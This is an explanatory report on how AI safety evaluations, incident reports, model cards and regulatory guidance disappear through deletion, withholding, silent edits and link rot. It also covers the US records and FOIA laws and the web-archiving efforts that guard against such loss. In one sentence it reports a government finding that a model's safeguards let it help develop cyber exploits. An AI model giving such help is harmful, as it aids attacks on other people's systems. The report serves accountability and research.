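# Protecting AI safety records, incident reports and model disclosures from political erasure

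## What AI safety records are and how they disappear

On 5 May 2026 the US Commerce Department posted a page announcing that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let government scientists test their AI models before release. By 11 May the address returned an error message, as Rozen reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

Much of what the public knows about the risks of advanced AI comes from test reports, accounts of accidents, companies' descriptions of their own products, and official guidance. Usually one body writes the document, keeps the original and decides who can read it. A *custodian* is a body that holds a copy of a record and controls access to it. *Political erasure* is the loss of public access to a record because an office-holder wants it removed or hidden. Web pages also disappear through neglect, and companies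 revise or withdraw documents for their own reasons, so a missing page is weak evidence of political erasure until someone has checked who held it and how it disappeared.

### Four kinds of record

A *government evaluation* is a government body's account of tests it ran on an AI model. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

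NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is an example of such a record. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July 2026, and NIST published it nine days later. The testers rated the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits (programs that use security flaws). NIST holds the master copy. Occasionally there is a second official custodian, as when CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, that July, which Representative Ro Khanna (2026) mentions in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

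An *incident report* records harm or near-harm involving an AI system. An authority that receives a report holds the master copy, but the best-known public collections began outside government. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, which was modeled on aviation's accident files and then had more than a thousand reports. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the database includes incidents in which an AI system played a part in causing, or nearly causing, harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the database's material comes mainly from news and trade media. The original account is therefore usually on a publisher's website, and the database's editors control only their own entry.

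How much survives the loss of the original then depends on what the editors stored. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer collection about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), keeps metadata and short quotations but does not redistribute full articles. It checks every week whether its sources are still available, and leaves out new leads until it can fetch a supporting source. If a newspaper later removes an article, the registry has only a quotation and a description of it.

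Developers write, publish and keep their own *model cards* and *system cards*. A model card describes a model's uses, limits, test results and safeguards, and a system card covers the deployed product. Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, stores cards in Git repositories, as *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) describes. Git, which is version-control software, ordinarily keeps earlier versions of a file so readers can see what changed, but an owner can still delete or rename the whole repository. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found 95 inaccessible repositories in its survey, 0.2% of the total. Model documentation in general is less orderly and is scattered across company papers, GitHub files and blog posts. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes its versioning as "ad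 hoc or entirely absent".

A system card can also survive intact but no longer describe the model people use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to models over the internet. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to check that the model answering a request is the one in the safety document. DeepSeek, for instance, has used the identifier "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. An archive of system cards therefore needs to record which model version each card refers to, if the developer discloses it.

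*Regulatory findings and guidance* are an authority's conclusions about a company or product, or its instructions on how to test and manage AI systems. In late 2026, for example, NIST was accepting public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", roughly how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The issuing agency holds the master copy, or the White House does if the document originated there. Separate laws govern agency records and presidential records.

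### Six ways of losing a record

A record is *destroyed* when its custodian's last copy is gone, and *removed* when the publisher takes it off the website but keeps the file. A reader with a dead link cannot tell which has happened. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a compliance document whose changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the three earlier texts are no longer on the portal that carried them. Anthropic presumably still has them and could repost them.

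After a page is removed, the publisher can restore it from its own file if a court orders it to, a new administration decides to, or the publisher changes its mind. After the file is destroyed, only copies held by others remain. A *mirror*, a complete copy held and served by a custodian independent of the original publisher, works in both cases if somebody made it in time. Records law is mainly useful against destruction, and mostly before it happens, because a finding that an official broke the law does not bring back a record once the last copy is gone.

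A *silent edit* is a change to a published document with no notice and no surviving earlier version at the source. The best measurements of silent edits concern safety frameworks, which set out how companies will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to collect every public version of these frameworks from twelve developers and found nine cases in which a company had put changed text at the same address, or under the same version label, as the old text.

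Zhu's main figures concern a milder problem, the gap between what changed from one labelled version to the next and what the company told readers. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and asked, for each material change, whether someone reading only the company's account of the revision would learn of it. The accounts left out 30% of the changes entirely, and 64% were either left out or mentioned without making clear what had changed or in which direction. This wider figure was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a language model did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 commitments. These were company decisions, and nothing in Zhu's data ties them to political pressure, but an agency could revise its guidance in the same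 way.

Guarding against silent edits takes a series of dated copies, made before anyone knows which of them will matter. A single mirror is not much help, because it may date from after the change and preserve the wrong text. Fourteen of Zhu's files came from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves web pages over time. Zhu could not retrieve three versions known to have existed.

*Withholding* is keeping a finished record from publication, by classification, instruction or silence. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement that disappeared in May 2026, said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased. NIST's news list for the centre shows evaluations of only a handful of models. In June, reports said CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (the most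 capable ones), and a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to allow the research to be published where possible. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that people expected the testing itself to continue inside government.

Mirrors can't help here, because no outside custodian ever had the file. The available remedies are a law that requires publication, a demand from Congress, or a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions. These remedies are slow and can fail. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under FOIA and reached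 an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A custodian can also *end the collection of data*, so that no later record exists. The nearest AI case is ambiguous. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan told CAISI to examine Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In August 2026 Khanna wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings in its latest evaluations, and asked whether it would test future models for this at all. If CAISI ran the tests and kept the results, someone could request them under FOIA, but if it never ran the tests, someone else has to run them.

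An outside laboratory can do that for an open-weight model even years later, as long as somebody has kept the weights. This is often not possible for tests of American models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST explained in the May announcement, and outside researchers do not ordinarily have those versions. If the government stops running such tests, most of that evidence will never exist.

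### Ordinary decay

The last way records disappear is *link rot*, in which a web address stops working because someone redesigned the site, let the domain lapse or tidied up old pages. This can happen without anyone wanting the record gone. Routine archiving and permanent addresses prevent most of the damage, and publishers who learn of a broken link will often repair it.

Link rot is common enough to distort any count of records removed for political reasons. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* randomly sampled just under a million pages from Common Crawl, a service that periodically saves snapshots of the web, with about 90,000 for each year from 2013 to 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of the pages were inaccessible. 16% of the sample had disappeared from sites that still worked, and the other 9% were on sites that were down entirely.

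| Pages in Pew's sample | Inaccessible by October 2023 |
|---|---|
| All years, 2013 to 2023 | 25% |
| From 2013 | 38% |
| From 2021 | about 20% |
| From 2023 | 8% |

In a separate sample of about 500,000 government pages, from federal to city level, 21% had at least one broken link. The figure was 23% for news pages, which the incident databases rely on heavily. The share of individual links that were dead was much lower, at 6% for government pages and 5% for news pages, because a typical page has many links.

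Finding that 380 of a thousand web pages listed in 2013 were missing ten years later would therefore not be evidence of a purge. It is more unusual for a page to disappear within a week of publication. If the 8% loss among 2023 pages accrued evenly over the months before the check, roughly a few pages in a thousand disappeared each week. On a large government site that is still a lot of pages, so the speed of a loss cannot establish its cause. Direct evidence about the decision is stronger. In the May 2026 case, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) cites a source who said CAISI staff were ordered, without explanation, to take the page down.

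Pew Research Center's figures include pages that disappeared for any reason, including deliberate deletion, so they set an upper limit on how many of the losses it could detect were due to neglect alone. They also miss a good deal, because the researchers counted a page as lost only if its address returned one of nine error codes showing that the page or its server was gone. They did not look for changed text, and a survey of existing web pages cannot detect a report that an agency never posted. This method can also miss a removed page. The address of the May announcement later redirected visitors to CAISI's website, so a check of this kind would probably have marked it as working.

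### Hashes

A reader of a dated copy also needs to know that it matches what the publisher posted. The basic tool for checking this is a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes. Zhu stored a hash for each framework file using SHA-256, a standard method that turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The word "hello" gives a hash beginning 2cf24dba. "Hello", which differs by one bit in the usual computer encoding, gives a hash beginning 185f8db3, and the rest of the two hashes differ just as much. Changing one "must" to "may" in a fifty-page safety framework also produces a new hash, and nobody knows a practical way to alter the file and keep the old one. Anyone who has the original hash can compute the hash of a copy from any source and compare the two. A mismatch doesn't show what changed, and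 the change may be trivial, since saving a PDF again can alter the file without changing the text. A hash also can't restore a lost document. It is only as reliable as the evidence of when someone recorded it, because a custodian who can replace both the file and the hash stored with it can make an edited version look original. Public logs of hashes exist for this reason.

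## How records law came to protect government documents, 1950 to 2018

Congress passed the Federal Records Act in 1950 to organize how agencies manage their records, and has amended it several times since. The act covers which records US agencies must keep and when they may destroy them. Public access falls mostly under other laws, so an agency can obey the act and still take a document off its website, or never publish it.

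### What agencies must keep

Section 3301 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Definition of records*, covers recorded information in any form that an agency made or received under federal law or while doing public business. The agency must also have preserved the information, or have reason to preserve it, as evidence of what the agency did or because the information is valuable. The definition excludes library material kept for reference and duplicates kept only for convenience. The older text listed books, papers, maps and photographs. Congress added "machine readable materials" in 1976 and replaced the whole list with "recorded information" in 2014. If it is unclear whether something is a record, the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, can make a decision that binds every agency.

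The law covers documents that agencies "received" as well as those they wrote, and according to the National Archives' *Records Basics*, it makes no difference who originated a document. A test report that an AI developer sends to CAISI is normally a federal record once staff use it in their work. Drafts can also be records if staff circulated them for comment and they contain something unique, such as substantive annotations. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies in a memo that using an AI platform does not in itself create a record, but that what goes into or comes out of one may be a record if the agency relies on it in a decision or circulates it (Government Executive, 2026). The transcripts behind a CAISI rating probably qualify, since the testers rely on them to reach their conclusions.

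An agency needs the Archivist's permission to destroy a record. It usually gets this through a *records schedule*, which sets how long the agency will keep each type of record and what will happen to it afterwards. The Archivist judges whether the records in a proposed schedule will have enough "administrative, legal, research, or other value" to keep after the proposed period. Under the U.S. Code's *Lists and schedules of records to be submitted to the Archivist*, the Archivist may approve disposal only after publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and letting people comment. The National Archives' *Records Schedules; Availability and Request for Comments* (2024), for example, was published on 16 September, with comments due by 1 November. Once approved, a schedule is mandatory. Records of permanent value eventually go to the National Archives.

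These procedures are the only lawful way to dispose of federal records, apart from a few special cases in the U.S. Code (2011), such as records that endanger life or property. But a schedule can cover records that do not exist yet. People comment on a category of documents, perhaps years before an important one is written, and the procedure does not give them a second notice when the retention period ends. Records that no schedule covers are safer, because the National Archives tells agencies in a checklist to keep them as permanent.

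Under the National Archives' *Abridged Checklist to Support Agencies Undergoing Reorganizations or Other Major Changes* (2025), a reorganised office remains legally responsible for its records as long as any part of it still operates. So the records of the US AI Safety Institute stayed protected when it became CAISI, and later CAISSI.

The U.S. Code's *Unlawful removal, destruction of records* (section 3106) requires the head of an agency to tell the Archivist about any actual or threatened unlawful removal, alteration, deletion or destruction of the agency's records. If someone has taken records unlawfully, the agency head must also start action through the Attorney General to recover them. Since 1984, if the agency head does not act within a reasonable time, the Archivist must ask the Attorney General to act and must inform Congress. In 2014 Congress extended this requirement to cases in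 which the agency head is, or is believed to be, taking part in the unlawful action.

This chain is weak because everyone in it answers to the President. The Archivist has to ask the Attorney General to act, but section 3106 does not require the Attorney General to agree, and the President can remove either of them. Deliberately destroying government records can also be a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Outsiders who suspect that records have been lost often begin with a letter. Farchadi (2025), a lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), asked the National Archives to investigate whether the Department of Homeland Security had failed to preserve text messages. The Archives could decide that nothing unlawful had happened.

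### The Nixon tapes

The Federal Records Act never applied to the President's own papers (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*, 2026). Presidents before Richard Nixon had treated their papers as private property. A month after resigning in August 1974, Nixon agreed with the Administrator of General Services to store about 42 million pages and 880 tape recordings near Nixon's California home. Neither side could open the collection without the other's consent. The agreement required the Administrator to destroy any tape Nixon chose from September 1979 onward, and all remaining tapes in September 1984 or when Nixon died, whichever came first.

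Ten days after the agreement was announced, thirteen senators introduced a bill to cancel it. The resulting law, the Presidential Recordings and Materials Preservation Act, put the tapes and papers in government custody and prohibited destroying them except as the law allowed. President Ford signed it on 19 December 1974, and Nixon sued the next day.

Nixon argued that Congress was interfering in the internal business of the presidency, and that advisers would stop speaking candidly if strangers could go through their papers. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments by seven votes to two in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). The Court reasoned that the materials would stay inside the executive branch, that Nixon could still claim privilege over particular documents, and that screening by archivists was a limited intrusion. Archivists had already done the same work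 in the libraries of Presidents from Hoover to Johnson without apparent harm. The Court did not rule on what the public could eventually see, because the rules for that had not taken effect.

Congress took Nixon's papers before the law passed, and an appeals court later held that they had been his property at the time. In 2000 the government agreed to pay his estate $18 million. *Nixon's Legal Legacy* (Montgomery, 1993) credits Nixon's long fight to recover the papers with ending the tradition of private ownership.

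Congress avoided the ownership problem for later presidencies with the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which applies to records from January 1981 onwards. The Act makes the official records of the President, the Vice President and their close staff public property from the start. It does not cover diaries and other purely private papers. According to Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*, a Justice Department official told Congress in 1978 that it had the power to do this, a view the department reversed in April 2026.

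A President in office has sole control of the records and can destroy those without "administrative, historical, informational, or evidentiary value" after getting the Archivist's written views. If the Archivist thinks Congress might be interested, the Archivist notifies Congress and the President has to wait at least 60 days, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026). The President can then destroy the records even if the Archivist objects. At the end of the presidency, the surviving records pass to the Archivist. The public can generally start requesting them after five years, but the President can restrict some categories, including national defence information and confidential advice, for up to twelve.

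The public must therefore wait at least five years after a presidency ends, and possibly much longer, to see a White House document on AI risk, unless the White House releases it earlier. Congress can object during the 60-day wait but has no veto.

### Who can go to court

A dispute over Henry Kissinger's telephone notes tested what an outsider could do about a breach of the Federal Records Act. While Kissinger was national security adviser and then Secretary of State, secretaries listened to his calls and wrote summaries and sometimes full transcripts. In 1976 Kissinger moved the notes from the State Department to a private estate in New York and donated them to the Library of Congress on terms that restricted access. The Archivist asked for them back, and Kissinger refused. People who had requested the notes under FOIA sued, and two lower courts held that those from his time as Secretary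 of State had to go back to the department.

In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order. It did not decide whether Kissinger had broken the records laws. It held that private parties could not sue under those laws even if he had, because Congress had written them to benefit the government and had left enforcement to officials. FOIA did not help the private parties either, because an agency cannot "withhold" a document that left its possession before anyone asked for it.

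The columnist William Safire had asked for the notes earlier, while they were still in Kissinger's office at the State Department. He lost too, because he had requested notes from Kissinger's time as a presidential assistant, and FOIA does not cover the President's immediate staff. Time's *How to keep them* concluded that officials could keep files from the public by removing them before a request arrived.

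A lawsuit over White House e-mail opened a partial way around the ruling. In January 1989, as the Reagan administration was ending, the journalist Scott Armstrong and others sued to stop the government from destroying messages on the computer systems of the White House and the National Security Council (NSC), the President's forum for foreign and security policy. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed some claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. Outsiders still could not sue an official directly for destroying a record in breach of the agency's rules, but they could argue that the rules were inadequate, or sue the agency head or the Archivist for failing to start the recovery process.

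The first kind of claim succeeded in *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the rules for electronic records arbitrary. The appeals court agreed that they were inadequate. *Memorandum Opinion* (2018), by another judge of the district court, relied on this line of cases and allowed all but one of the claims to proceed in a suit against the Environmental Protection Agency and the Archivist. The ruling let the plaintiffs try to prove that the agency had broken the law, but did not decide whether it had.

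The second kind brought the Kissinger notes back into dispute. The National Security Archive, a private research institute, drafted a complaint against the Archivist and the Secretary of State for failing to recover them. The government obtained copies in 2001, about 25 years after the originals left the State Department.

In *Armstrong v. Bush*, the judges held that courts could not review the President's compliance with the Presidential Records Act. In 2020 a district judge dismissed *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Trump* for that reason. The judge added that the ruling did not endorse the practices at issue or find that the White House was complying.

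If an official at CAISI deleted the raw results of an evaluation without authority, a researcher could not sue over the deletion itself. If the agency head and the Archivist learned of the deletion and did nothing, the researcher could ask a court to make them start the process in section 3106, but by then there might be no copy of the results left to recover.

### Which White House offices fall under which law

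The Federal Records Act and the Presidential Records Act are mutually exclusive, and the Federal Records Act covers the same bodies as FOIA. A White House office that counts as an "agency" must follow approved records schedules and answer FOIA requests straight away. Any other White House office keeps presidential records, which are subject to a long wait for public access and weak court review.

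Judges look at three factors: how closely the office works with the President, whether it has a self-contained structure, and what authority it has to act on its own. In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996), the D.C. Circuit applied this test to the NSC. The council had the structure of an agency, with about 150 staff, a budget and clear lines of command. It did not meet the other two factors, because the President chairs it and its staff mainly advise and assist. The plaintiffs had earlier won on e-mail rules, but this decision placed the NSC outside the Federal Records Act altogether.

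| White House body | Agency? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Environmental Quality | Yes | Issues guidelines to other agencies and coordinates their programmes |
| Office of Science and Technology | Yes | Evaluates federal science programmes and supports research |
| Office of Management and Budget | Yes | Partly because it has a legal duty to give Congress budget information |
| National Security Council | No | Works closely with the President and mainly advises |
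| Council of Economic Advisers | No | Has no regulatory power |
| Task Force on Regulatory Relief | No | A group of senior presidential advisers |
| Executive Residence staff | No | Run the President's home under the President's direction |

This produces some arbitrary results for AI policy. A paper on model testing is a presidential record if NSC staff write and keep it, while a similar paper from the Office of Management and Budget is a federal record. If the NSC sends its paper to the Commerce Department, the copy there may be a federal record because the department received it. Someone seeking the unpublished AI testing framework of August 2026 must therefore find out which offices hold it.

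### Taking down a web page

The National Archives treats copies on a website as records in their own right, because they serve a separate purpose, informing the public. Its *NARA Guidance on Managing Web Records Background* (2005) tells agencies to schedule web records and delete them only with approved authority. An agency can keep a record without keeping it online. In 2018, under the *Web Records* schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, staff took cancelled directives off the public site and kept them on the internal network for another 15 years. Press releases came off the site seven years after the fiscal year in which GSA issued them. GSA's *What are web records?* repeats the seven-year rule and makes the office that wrote a document responsible for keeping the record.

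The official copy may also have been somewhere else all along, as the government's Chief Records Officer pointed out in a letter that appeared in E Pluribus Unum's *Chief Records Officer of the United States* (2025). So the disappearance of NIST's AI testing announcement in May 2026 did not by itself breach the Federal Records Act. NIST would have breached the Act if it had also destroyed its last copy without authority.

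Text that existed only on the website is more exposed because, according to the National Archives' *NARA Guidance on Scheduling Web Records* (2005), the web version is then the only official copy. Most web records will probably be temporary, according to the same guidance. An agency decides how often to save snapshots based on its business needs and risks, and its records schedule determines how long it keeps old versions of a page. An agency with a permissive schedule could replace a paragraph of AI guidance and later discard the old wording without breaking the Act. Records law is therefore a poor defence against silent edits, even though section 3106 covers unlawful alteration.

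### Laws on public access

The Paperwork Reduction Act comes closest to dealing with removals. Since 1995 it has required agencies to give the public timely and equitable access to public information, and to give adequate notice when they start, substantially change or end a "significant" information product. The plaintiffs in *Doctors for America v. OPM* relied on this law in 2025 to challenge the removal of federal health pages. The Act does not define "significant" or say how much notice is adequate, and an agency that gives proper notice can take the product down. A challenge under the Act would probably be stronger for a regular series of AI evaluations than for a single blog post, since ending a series is easier to describe as ending a significant product.

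FOIA works mainly through requests, and an agency normally has 20 working days to decide on one. A requester who gets a refusal or no answer can sue, and the agency must then show that an exemption applies. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release any other part it can reasonably separate.

Four of the nine exemptions are likely to matter for AI evaluations. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information about national defence or foreign policy, and exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that a company supplied. Exemption 5 covers internal communications that the agency could keep from an opponent in court, including staff advice given before a decision.

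Several of these exemptions could apply at once to records of a cyber test of an unreleased American model. Officials might classify the successful attacks, the developer might have supplied technical details in confidence, and the agency might describe the draft findings as internal advice. Records of CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models are easier to obtain because their developers have not given CAISI secrets to protect, though classification could still block their release.

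Delay is often as much of a problem as refusal. Adam Marshall, who has litigated FOIA requests for journalists for more than a decade, reports in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that fiscal 2025 brought a record 1.7 million requests and the largest backlog yet. Simple requests to the Education Department took an average of 171 days. Marshall writes that many reporters have given up on FOIA for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. AI test results released that late may describe a model that is no longer in use.

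FOIA also requires agencies to post some records online without waiting for a request. These include final decisions in individual cases, policy statements that have not appeared in the Federal Register, and staff manuals that affect the public. Agencies must also post a record they have already released if three or more people have asked for it, or if they expect more requests. An ordinary research report or test result does not clearly fit the first three categories, so the rule on repeat requests is probably the most useful for AI evaluations. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2017 that a judge enforcing these duties could order an agency to give the records to the plaintiff but not to post them for everyone. The federal appeals court in San Francisco disagreed in 2019, in a case about animal-welfare inspection records that the Agriculture Department had taken off its website.

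Congress passed the OPEN Government Data Act in December 2018 as part of a wider law on the use of evidence in government, and President Trump signed it the following month. The Act requires agencies to keep an inventory of their data and publish public data in open, machine-readable formats by default. This could include the question-by-question scores behind an AI evaluation, which are often more useful to other researchers than the written summary. Agencies can still withhold data that FOIA exempts, and the Act does not create a right for outsiders to sue.

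### Numbered reports and blog posts

NIST gives many of its technical publications a number and a DOI (digital object identifier), which redirects readers to the document's current address. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, for example, is NIST AI 100-1. A DOI helps prevent broken links because the publisher can update the address behind it when a website changes. But if NIST removed the file, the DOI's registered title and date would help prove that the document had existed, and readers would have to find a copy elsewhere.

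A document is better protected if the Government Publishing Office (GPO) holds a copy. GPO belongs to the legislative branch, so the Commerce Secretary cannot order it to delete a file. GPO also signs its files digitally. For example, its copy of section 3106 in the U.S. Code carries an attestation that the document "has not been altered" since GPO released it. The signature does not protect against changes an agency made before sending the file. The President also nominates GPO's director, so the office is not completely independent of the White House.

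GPO also has to receive the document. The law requires agencies to supply their publications for a national network of depository libraries, but it exempts classified material and documents that the agency considers for official use only. A document can have a number and a DOI without having reached GPO, so someone has to check each title.

Records law slightly favours formal reports. The National Archives requires agencies to keep official sets of their publications and reports, but expects most web records to be temporary. A numbered report is harder to erase than a blog post if GPO or a library has the file, but only slightly harder if NIST has the only copy.

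### The British approach

The UK's Public Records Act 1958 requires government departments to select records worth keeping and transfer them to the country's National Archives, originally within 30 years. Parliament shortened the deadline to 20 years in 2010. Departments can keep records longer with ministerial approval. The Act contains no criminal penalty for destroying a record, but the UK's freedom of information law makes it an offence to destroy one to keep it from someone who has requested it.

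The United Kingdom and the United States differ more in how they archive government websites. The National Archives in London runs the UK Government Web Archive, which repeatedly copies central government websites and lets anyone read the old versions online. Departments can redirect dead links to the archived pages. In the United States, the National Archives stopped making its own copies of agency websites once it had issued guidance on how agencies should manage them. In 2008 it still planned to copy the websites of Congress, which the Federal Records Act does not cover, and to receive a snapshot of the White House site at the end of the administration.

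UK AISI is part of a government department, so its records come under the 1958 Act and its public pages are within the web archive's scope. If the archive visited while a page was up, a British reader may be able to read it the same day it is withdrawn, without a lawsuit or request. A page that lasts less than a week, as NIST's announcement did, could easily appear and disappear between two visits. The archive is also a government body, so it is not the independent custodian that a mirror requires.

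### Documents that only companies hold

A system card on a developer's website is not a federal record. If CAISI staff save a copy and use it in an assessment, that copy becomes a federal record, and the government must keep it for as long as the records schedule requires. The developer can still change or delete the original. A copy that staff save only for reference is not protected, because the National Archives does not count outside publications used that way as records.

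The Supreme Court decided *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) on the same day as Kissinger's case. The requesters wanted raw data that private researchers held from a federally funded diabetes study. The funding agency had the right to obtain the data but had never done so, and the Court held that they were not agency records under FOIA. If an AI developer shows test results to government staff on the developer's own computers and never hands them over, those results would probably also be out of reach. Notes that the staff took back to the office could be federal records.

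The records laws do not generally require a developer to keep a test result that it has never given to an agency, or to tell anyone that the test took place. The developer can usually delete the file unless another law, a contract or a pending lawsuit requires otherwise.

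## Web archives and the environmental data rescue, 1996 to 2020

People can still read a document that an agency or company has lawfully taken off its website if somebody else has a copy. Libraries usually make such copies by web archiving, which uses software to save web pages as they stood on a particular date. Volunteers gave the method a hard test after the November 2016 election, when they tried to copy the US government's environmental data before Donald Trump's appointees could remove it.

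### How a web archive works

A *crawler* is a program that downloads web pages from a starting list of addresses, called *seeds*, and then downloads the pages they link to. In 2006 the Internet Archive ran weekly and monthly crawls under contract for the Library of Congress. The Library counted more than 114.5 million files from 294 seeds, though many of the files were presumably repeat copies of the same pages.

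The crawler stores what it downloads in WARC (web archive) files. Each file holds many captures, and each capture consists of the address, the date and time, and the server's complete response, including technical headers that a browser normally hides. A separate index records where each capture is stored. The End of Term Web Archive's *End of Term 2008 Dataset*, for instance, consists of WARC files with indexes in CDX format.

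To *replay* a page, software looks up its address and date in the index, retrieves the capture, and rewrites the links to point to other archived pages instead of the live site. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine does this for anyone with a browser. The crawler may have downloaded a page's text on one day and a chart on another, so a replayed page can show a combination that no visitor ever saw. In a dispute over wording, the capture of the particular file is safer evidence than the appearance of the whole page.

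Crawlers follow links, so they miss content that appears only after a visitor submits a request. In the usual case, which Johnson and Kubas describe in *Spotlight on Digital Government Information Preservation*, a visitor fills in a form, the server uses the answers to query a database, and the results appear on a new page. No link leads to those results, so a crawler saves only the empty form. To copy the data, someone has to work out how the form queries the database and then write a program that sends query after query. Many calculators and interactive maps have a similar problem, because part of the program runs on the agency's server, where the crawler can't copy it.

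Most AI safety documents are easier to archive, because a system card or a government test report is usually a page or a PDF that any crawler can save. A searchable incident database or a dashboard of test scores could take longer to save, unless its operator offers a full download.

### The End of Term crawls

Brewster Kahle founded the Internet Archive in 1996 as an "Internet library", according to the National Coalition for History. It became much more important for preserving government websites in 2008, when the National Archives stopped doing so.

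The National Archives copied agency websites in 2000 and 2004, but on 27 March 2008 it told agencies that it would not do so at the end of George W. Bush's presidency. Its *Web Harvest Background Information* (2008) described the earlier copies as a precaution taken before guidance on web records existed. The memo to agencies, quoted in Brooklyn Law School's *NARA's Web Harvest Program to End*, also cited competing priorities, the resources required, and the copies already available from sites such as that of the Internet Archive, a private charity. Route Fifty's *NARA* (2008) reported another argument, that most material on websites is not an official record, which seems inconsistent with the National Archives' own 2005 guidance.

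Seneca, Grotke and colleagues recount that in May 2008 five institutions agreed to copy the federal web: the Internet Archive, the Government Publishing Office, the Library of Congress, the California Digital Library and the University of North Texas. They had no funding and very little notice. The Internet Archive ran most of the crawls, and the others filled gaps and covered some subjects in more depth. The collection came to 16 terabytes, according to Free Government Information.

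The Library of Congress announced the project with an estimate that a website lasts 44 days. Pew Research Center's later figures suggest this is far too low, unless the estimate counted any change to a site as the end of it. The project was justified even if sites last much longer, because a new administration can replace a whole site in a day.

They repeated the exercise in 2012 and 2016, and the collection grew quickly. A participant who commented on Johnson and Kubas's article put the 2016 collection at about 300 terabytes. It included some 310 million web addresses and 12 million files from FTP servers, which agencies use to distribute large files. By 2024 the National Archives had become a partner, and its *Announcing the 2024 End of Term Web Archive Initiative* (2024) put the total for all the crawls at more than 500 terabytes.

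The main weakness of the End of Term crawls is that they cluster around changes of president. Other governments copy their websites more often. Iceland has crawled its whole national domain since 2004, and the European Union's Publications Office copies EU websites four times a year, according to Nost, Gehrke and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020*. Even a quarterly crawl would probably have missed NIST's short-lived AI testing announcement of May 2026. The Wayback Machine, which saves pages at varying intervals all year, had a better chance of capturing it, but that depended on a crawler or a person visiting in time.

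### Warnings from Washington and Ottawa

People who worried about federal data in 2016 had precedents in mind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration removed large amounts of information from agency websites, saying it was sensitive. Nost and colleagues distinguish this from what came later because officials chose types of information that attackers might use, rather than singling out particular policies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept its climate change pages online throughout.

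Canada under Stephen Harper, the Conservative prime minister until 2015, was the precedent people mentioned most. Janz (2019), in *The Data Refuge Project for Protecting Federal Data in the United States*, writes that Americans had watched Harper's government cut off access to Canadian scientists and eliminate information about the environment. Janz cites an August 2015 CBC News report about the closing of a research library, which a union blamed on the government's hostility to science. Lamdan (2018), in *Lessons from DataRescue*, writes that Michelle Murphy, a scholar who had seen data destroyed and government employees silenced under Harper, led the first rescue effort.

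### From Toronto to Philadelphia

The first event, "Guerrilla Archiving", took place at the University of Toronto in December 2016. Its organisers later formed the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network of academics and non-profit groups. Librarians and environmental humanities fellows at the University of Pennsylvania in Philadelphia set up DataRefuge and held an event in January 2017. Rothfritz (2026), in *Preserving Under Pressure*, counts more than 50 events with nearly 1,500 participants. Organisers in New York had to turn people away.

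Janz, who helped run DataRefuge, thought that budget cuts were a more pressing threat than deletion. Government employees look after almost all federal data on government systems, and if an agency loses its funding, the staff who understand the data may leave and the servers may fall into disrepair. An administration could lose data this way without ordering anyone to delete a file, and it would be hard to prove that the loss was political erasure rather than ordinary neglect.

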